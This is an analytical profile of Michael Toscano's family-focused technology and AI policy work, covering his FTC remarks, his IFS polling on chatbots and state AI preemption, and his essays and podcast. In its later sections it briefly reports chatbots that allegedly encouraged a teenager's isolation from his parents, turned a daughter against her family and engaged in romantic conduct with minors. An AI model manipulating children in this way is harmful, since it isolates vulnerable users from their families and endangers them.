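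A free-market conservative has good reasons to hesitate over the statement of principles. The statement favours technology that enhances workers over technology that replaces them, but the same machine often does both, and it gives no test for telling which a machine will mostly do and doesn't say who would decide. It also calls for more people to work from home and for fewer "virtual substitutes to embodied life", though remote work itself replaces an office with a screen. Gaps are to be expected in a short statement, but these concern issues on which the two wings of the coalition disagree. The alliance was under strain within months, when Toscano joined the campaign against a Republican proposal to stop states from regulating AI.

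### The FTC workshop

On 4 June 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) held a day of talks on children and technology. According to the event transcript, *The Attention Economy* (FTC, 2025), Toscano sat on the first panel with Dawn Hawkins, a campaigner against sexual exploitation, and Maurine Molak, whose 16-year-old son died by suicide after months of cyberbullying. Chris Mufarrige, who heads the agency's consumer protection bureau, moderated and put some common objections to the panelists.

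He asked first about the view that platforms are neutral. Toscano answered that "there's never been a technology that is neutral", because each one lets people do new things and so changes the community that adopts it. He added that a community can design its values into a technology and has a political responsibility to do so. It's hard to dispute that a community can do this, but that doesn't settle which values it should choose or whether a legislature is the right body to choose them.

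Mufarrige then raised the argument that parents alone are responsible for what their children do online, and that limits imposed by government or companies infringe their rights. Toscano replied that relying on parents "is not a workable system anymore" and that the state should come "alongside" them. That is a good answer for laws requiring parental consent, since a parent can still say yes, but a weaker one for the "bell to bell" school phone bans he praised in the same session, which apply even when parents want their child to keep a phone.

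His policy requests were mostly familiar from his state work: parental consent for each app download, a legal duty of care for platforms, and penalties heavy enough to make bad behaviour "too risky". He called age verification the "anchor" for all of it. He said he had supported checks by each platform but had recently begun working for checks at the app store, which could pass a signal about a child's age to every app. He also complained that stores often put the download button at the top of an app's page and the warnings far below, so parents' consent isn't really informed. He credited this point to Melissa McKay, the Utah campaigner, who was in the audience.

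Toscano's most personal argument was that smartphones weaken a family's shared life. A television showed everyone in the room the same thing, and parents who disliked it could change the channel. With phones, each person follows "one highly individualized rabbit hole after another", and the family no longer has a "common world". He took the idea from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that common sense depends on people seeing and hearing the same things. He wondered how much political polarisation comes from the loss of this shared experience, but had no evidence that it does. He wasn't sure what to do. He thought the problem as a whole probably had no political fix, though it might have a cultural one, and he saw a place for partial measures such as the school bans.

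He ended by calling Meta's special accounts for teenagers "a real step forward" and saying that Apple and Google had begun to offer age checks because regulation was looming. He asked the FTC to bring companies, government and families together for formal talks, and said he would prefer voluntary changes made "with the threat of the state" to the use of state power. This position is milder than that of his 2022 essay, which called for taming the large companies. His explanation for the companies' behaviour is plausible, but he inferred it from the timing. In April, IFS had made a stronger claim, that Toscano's work had influenced Apple's decision to restrict apps by age.

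Nobody on the panel disagreed with him, and many of the day's speakers were his allies. They included five people he thanked in the Bullivant interview for their help with age verification and the AI campaign: Hawkins, McKay, Morell, Wes Hodges of Heritage and Joseph Kohm of the Family Policy Alliance. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called Morell "one of my favorite thinkers on this issue". Unlike Toscano, Ferguson also used his remarks to warn against regulating "too heavily and too broadly". He said that light regulation had helped to make America the leader in innovation, particularly in the AI race with China.

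### Allies and other venues

Morell has been Toscano's closest partner on policy. She directs EPPC's technology programme, and wrote model legislation with him before they worked on the statement. Heritage has supplied money and a co-author. In the fight over state AI laws, it also supplied Hodges, Cochrane and Annie Chestnut Tutor's analyses of the bill, which Toscano called "critical to our success". Cochrane's later move to IFS brought Heritage and IFS closer.

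Some of the same people have since set up the Alliance for a Better Future to campaign on AI. In March 2026 Mitchell reported in *Pro-Family Tech Coalition Launches to Protect Kids from AI Threats* that it planned to spend at least eight figures that year. Littlejohn, by then at the think tank American Compass, chairs its policy council, and Cochrane is a founding member of its advisory council. Toscano also has an ally in industry, Tim Estes, who runs the AI company AngelQ. Toscano calls him a "warrior for child safety online".

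Toscano also co-founded the Faith Family Technology Network, according to *Michael Toscano*, his current staff biography at the Institute for Family Studies. The biography doesn't explain what the network does or who founded it with him, so its importance is hard to judge. The network's name suggests a connection to religious groups, whose leaders Toscano counts among the members of his "mass movement".

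Other appearances have been more about ideas than bills. The Intercollegiate Studies Institute, which promotes conservative thought among students, brought him together with five others for an informal, almost two-hour discussion. They included the writer Leah Libresco Sargeant, who signed the statement, and the political scientist Gladden Pappin. The institute's *Technology & The American Family* still lists Toscano as executive director, so the conversation probably took place before April 2025. The group discussed AI, faith and falling fertility, but spent the most time, around 40 minutes, on building communities.

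In May 2026 he spoke to listeners outside the conservative movement on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for its warnings about the dangers of advanced AI. The episode, *Why AI Chatbots Are a Rival to the Family*, was about family-centred AI policy.

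## How did Toscano's work turn to AI policy?

Toscano published his first research on AI, a survey about friendship and romance, in 2024, while he was still executive director. Within a year he was campaigning against a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Most of his published work on AI since then has been about who should regulate chatbots and what the rules should require.

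### The AI companion survey

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use as a friend, confidant or romantic partner, whether or not its maker designed it for that. In November 2024, Toscano and Wendy Wang, the research director of IFS, published *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships*, a report on how young Americans felt about having one (Wang and Toscano, 2024). Between 20 May and 7 June, the polling company YouGov had surveyed 2,000 adults aged 18 to 39, half from Generation Z and half millennials. The report describes the survey as part of the Family First Technology Initiative.

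One per cent of respondents said they already had an AI friend and another 10 per cent were open to having one, while 57 per cent were uncomfortable with the idea or opposed it on ethical grounds. Among those neither married nor living with a partner, 7 per cent were open to an AI romance and 71 per cent were uncomfortable or opposed.

The report's subtitle instead features the 25 per cent who believed that AI partners could replace real-life romance. The question was how likely it was that AI girlfriends and boyfriends "have the potential to replace" human ones. Someone who dreads that prospect can still think it likely, so the 25 per cent figure doesn't measure demand for AI partners.

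Wang and Toscano also found that single people who watched pornography daily were twice as likely to be open to an AI romance as those who rarely or never did. This was a direct comparison, so other differences between the groups, such as the share of men, may explain part of the gap. Among single people earning under $40,000, 64 per cent rejected an AI partner, compared with more than 80 per cent of those earning $100,000 or more. Yet people from poorer families were also more worried about AI's effect on society. Wang and Toscano wondered whether the decline of marriage among poorer Americans made them more open to AI partners despite this worry. They left the question unanswered, but it connected AI to the institute's main subject.

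They called the 1 per cent with an AI friend "the beginning of a profound change", a strong claim to base on about 20 people. Later surveys suggest that they were right to expect growth. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* describes a survey by IFS and Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute of 2,431 adults aged 18 to 30. Fifteen per cent of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used chatbots that simulate a romantic partner. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI models. The three surveys asked different questions of different age groups, so they can't show how fast the practice has grown.

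### The state AI moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate softened the ban so that states could still regulate AI, but those that did would lose federal money for broadband and for adopting AI.

Supporters argued that the United States was in a contest with China and had to develop AI as fast as possible, and that overregulation by the states could slow it down. They also expected Congress to eventually pass a comprehensive federal law, which would make state laws unnecessary at best. There is a serious case for a single national rule, since a company that sells the same chatbot everywhere would otherwise have to satisfy up to fifty legislatures. But the moratorium would have removed the state rules without replacing them with a national one.

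Toscano mainly objected that Congress was about to "repeat the Section 230 fiasco", as he told Bullivant. He meant that courts had read Section 230's protections for platforms so broadly that online companies became immune from "practically any liability whatsoever". He thought the moratorium would similarly shield AI companies from liability for harm to children, families and workers.

The comparison with Section 230 works better as political history than as law. In both cases Congress set out to protect a new industry before anyone knew what harm it would do, and in 2025 it had no replacement rules ready. But Section 230 is a permanent defence against lawsuits over what users post, whereas the moratorium was temporary and aimed at state regulation, which is different from immunity from lawsuits.

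IFS also had more specific objections. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) listed state laws at risk, including a Utah law that stops mental health chatbots from advertising to their users. Others require AI companions to disclose that they aren't human, or ban the use of AI to make pornographic deepfakes.

Toscano and Grant Bailey, a research associate at IFS, published the article on 25 June to report a poll from a week earlier. YouGov had asked 763 people who voted in 2024 for their view of legislation in Congress that "would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Fifty-five per cent opposed it, 18 per cent favoured it and 27 per cent were not sure. Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 points, and voters aged 18 to 34 by more than 7 to 1.

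The question is short and fairly neutral, although it describes the House's outright ban and not the Senate's funding condition. It also gives neither side's reasons, and the supporters' arguments might have moved some of the more than a quarter of voters who were unsure. The 7 to 1 figure is the least reliable, because a sample of 763 includes relatively few young adults and a handful of extra supporters would change the ratio a lot. In May, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) had reported similar results from a survey with Echelon Insights, though Common Sense Media was also campaigning against the ban.

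On 1 July Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium. "This body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate, and pointed out that the states had done so. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Toscano described the institute's part as public education through letters, editorials and, above all, the poll. He gave most of the credit to Blackburn and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who had opposed the provision publicly and under heavy pressure.

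### Chatbots and preemption

The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Its supporters tried again that autumn. By then, Toscano was asking Congress to impose new duties on AI companies as well as defending the states' right to act.

He and Ken Burchfiel set out those duties in September in the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* (2025). They cited the suicides of 16-year-old Adam Raine and 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, which they blamed on chatbots, and a Reuters finding that Meta's internal rules allowed its AI to act romantically with minors. In a YouGov poll of 2,000 adults, about nine in ten agreed that the law should ban sexual chatbot conversations with minors, let families sue over harm to a child, and impose a "duty of loyalty" that would oblige AI companies to act in their users' best interests, much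 as doctors and lawyers must.

Toscano and Hayden (2025) wrote about these results in the Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, and told Republicans in Congress that they "have a mandate, if they want it". The right to sue is easier to put into practice than a duty of loyalty, because courts already decide whether products have injured people. A duty of loyalty is hard to apply to children because the user is the child, who may disagree with the parents about his or her best interests. The poll had no question about whose view should count.

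The poll is also weaker evidence against preemption than IFS suggested. Voters had to choose which should be the higher priority for Congress, "preventing states from passing their own AI laws that could burden tech companies" or protecting children from "addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide". Ninety per cent chose protecting children. Few people would choose otherwise, and Congress could do both in one law. Toscano and Burchfiel still concluded that voters "clearly do not want Congress blocking states". The format also inflated agreement. In June, 27 per cent of voters had chosen "not sure", but the September questions did not list that answer, and at most four of 2,000 people gave it.

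In November, Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. IFS polled another 1,000 people and again reported 3 to 1 opposition. In the press release, which RCN America Virginia (2025) reposted, Toscano said that people would not sacrifice "family and community wellbeing" for technological advancement. The attempt failed, and President Trump then signed an executive order telling his AI adviser David Sacks and the director of the White House science office to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress.

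In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) describe the proposals that followed. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published one, and so did Blackburn, the senator who had led the fight against the moratorium. The title of her bill promised to eliminate "regulatory interstate chaos", so even she accepted part of the case for a national rule. By January 2026 the argument was largely about what a national law should contain.

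For this report, Toscano and the demographer Lyman Stone surveyed almost 6,200 people, nationally and in six mostly Republican states. About 80 per cent wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and 62 per cent thought states should be free to regulate AI. Toscano and Stone also asked about statements by public figures without naming the speakers. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", while 32 per cent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing civilisation has created.

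The report includes the best-designed test in the institute's AI polling. Each respondent read about a candidate for Congress from one party who supported one of three policies, chosen at random: liability for harm to children, limits on state AI laws, or faster permits for data-centre power. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Random assignment means that differences between the groups reflect the positions themselves, though Toscano and Stone acknowledge that what people tell a pollster isn't the same as how they will vote.

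Liability won support from both parties. On preemption, Republicans nationally were close to neutral. Those in strongly Republican states turned against candidates who supported it, while those in Democratic states favoured such candidates. These results are more complicated than 3 to 1 and don't fit the report's claim that "there are absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners". The wording of the choices also matters. In a 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that half wanted states to act until Congress does and only 16 per cent would override state laws entirely. That institute is also an advocacy group, but its question allowed for Congress eventually taking over.

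### *Leaving Home to Save It*

In March 2026, the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy published Toscano's essay *Leaving Home to Save It* online. In it, Toscano (2026) describes his work as a "Quixotic effort" to regulate generative AI by "seeding laws in state capitols" that make companies liable.

In the essay, Toscano also recounts his earliest memory of arguing about automation. About ten years before writing it, as a junior employee of a prominent north-eastern think tank, he filled a seat at a dinner where the guests predicted that automation would destroy jobs on a catastrophic scale and agreed that nothing could be done. When he asked why the law couldn't cap the number of jobs a company may automate away, the other guests laughed. He doesn't name the think tank, but the description fits the Manhattan Institute, where he had worked as a fundraiser. He now considers a cap "perhaps inadvisable"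 and prefers to reward companies for raising workers' skills, an approach he takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu.

He argues more broadly that society should "redistribute disconnection". He writes that rich Silicon Valley families can send their children to screen-free schools, while charities funded by technology companies spent a decade insisting that poor children would fall behind without devices. He cites research showing that children in poorer families spend about two hours more a day on screens, and a leaked investment presentation that noted heavier social media use among poorer households under the title "cheap dopamine as an investment thesis".

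For this reason he calls measures that make social media, smartphones and chatbots safer for children "limited remedies". He thinks age checks that keep children out altogether are critical, but he puts more weight on extending the principle of the all-day school phone ban to churches, restaurants, parks and other places where people need to pay attention together. The figures show a class gap in screen use but not its cause. If poorer parents rely on screens because they work long hours and can't pay for childcare, phone-free restaurants won't help them much.

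Toscano also writes that the GUARD Act is "directly influenced by the work of my friends and me", but he does not explain how. The bill, from two Republican and two Democratic senators, would bar anyone under 18 from AI chatbots and require age checks to enforce the ban. It extends to chatbots the age checks that he and his allies had promoted for pornography sites, but it is stricter than their model bill on social media, which allowed access with a parent's consent.

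He also says that *A Future for the Family* led to a continuing conversation with several "prominent, even famous" people in Silicon Valley, whom he doesn't name. They told him that colleagues believed they were creating a god. The conversation persuaded him that the fight over AI is partly religious.

### Safety testing and the Future of Life Institute podcast

In spring 2026 the White House, which had opposed testing advanced AI models before release, began to consider making such tests mandatory, a change Toscano could support. The president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the approval of new drugs. On 7 May the Institute for Family Studies (IFS) polled 1,000 people. *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 82 per cent of voters supported testing and 4 per cent opposed it.

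Toscano, Burchfiel and Daniel Cochrane used the poll to argue for broader tests of AI. It found that 87 per cent of voters wanted AI evaluated for its effect on children and families, and 88 per cent for national security. Experts, the three wrote, concentrate on security, finance and cyberattacks. They have a point about what experts neglect, but a model's effect on family life is harder to test before release than its ability to help someone break into a computer network. The effect may take years to appear and depends on how each family uses the model.

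Later that month, Toscano discussed AI companions, self-harm and schools on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. According to the show notes, he argues that technology should be accountable to families and to children's development, and that this may require governance across all of society.

The episode's title calls chatbots "a rival to the family", and Toscano's writing from the same period gives examples. In the Mere Orthodoxy essay, he writes that Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for homework, and that six months later it was telling him that it would understand his pain but his parents would not. The January report quotes a parent who wrote that ChatGPT had "acted like a teenage best friend" and convinced their daughter to hate her family. In both accounts, the child confides in the chatbot instead of the parents. The parent's story is an unverified survey comment, and neither case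 shows how common the problem is.

Toscano also argues on the podcast that a chatbot's "infinite patience" can harm a child's growth, because children have to learn to deal with friends and parents who get tired, take offence and want something in return. In the essay he makes a related point, borrowed from Jonathan Haidt, that children become resilient through free play with other children.

Some researchers share the concern. On a podcast from Northwestern University's Ryan Institute on Complexity, an MIT researcher said that chatbots that never push back are dangerous. In an interview published by the University of Chicago, the paediatric surgeon Dana Suskind said that AI cannot replace the responsive human contact a young child's development depends on. These are expert judgements, not trials of how patient chatbots affect children over time. The argument is also much stronger for companion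 chatbots than for tutors, since a child who needs to hear fractions explained ten times may be better off with a teacher who never gets impatient.

The podcast also covers Catholic social teaching, the Church's body of doctrine on economic and political life. One of its principles, subsidiarity, holds that larger institutions should support smaller ones, such as the family, without taking over what the smaller ones can do themselves. This fits with Toscano's earlier remark to the Federal Trade Commission that the state should come "alongside" parents. In June, the Institute for Family Studies' *The Anti-Chatbot Alliance* (2026) announced that the podcast's host organisation, the Future of Life Institute, was supporting a conference of Catholic groups on AI. New Polity, a Catholic organisation, planned to hold the conference in Ohio that October.

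About ten minutes of the episode concern "double movement politics". The economic historian Karl Polanyi used "double movement" in *The Great Transformation* (1944) for a pattern he saw in the nineteenth century. As markets spread into more of life, people pushed back to protect themselves, for instance with factory laws and trade unions. Toscano had described something similar at the National Conservatism conference, where he said that the politics of technology was accelerating along with AI. But Polanyi also traced fascism to the breakdown of market society, so popular resistance would not necessarily lead to the policies Toscano wants.

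### AI in schools

Some school systems soon resisted AI. At the start of September 2026, New York City banned AI in its classrooms up to eighth grade for the school year and blocked companion chatbots for all pupils. Los Angeles followed two days later with a ban covering every grade. Toscano had worked on a poll about AI in schools, which Hayden and colleagues published on 9 September. YouGov had surveyed 2,000 parents of school-age children for it in July.

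YouGov asked parents whether they backed a policy to "pause the introduction of AI into schools". Seventy-five per cent were in favour and 25 per cent against. Among parents of high-school pupils, the split was 72 to 28. Republicans supported a pause by 3 to 1, and Democrats by a similar margin. Parents' education made no difference. That result is useful to Toscano because it suggests that less-educated parents don't see classroom AI as a chance for their children to catch up.

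The article doesn't reproduce the description that "such a policy" refers to, so readers can't tell what parents had just read. The two figures add up to 100, so no parents are counted as undecided. Pausing the "introduction" of AI is also a milder step than banning tools that pupils already use, as the two cities did. The authors promised a fuller report for November.

In March, Quinnipiac University's independent poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported similar unease. A growing number of Americans saw more harm than good in AI's effect on education and their daily lives. A slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and concern about it outweighed excitement.

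These results make it unlikely that IFS created the public mood it reported through its choice of questions, but they don't confirm margins of 9 to 1 or support for any particular law. An advocacy group chooses the topics, wording and timing of its polls, so they are most useful for showing that a policy isn't obviously unpopular, which is often what a nervous legislator wants to know. They are much less useful for judging how people would weigh that policy against its drawbacks. Quinnipiac also found that Americans were using AI more even as their opinion of it fell.
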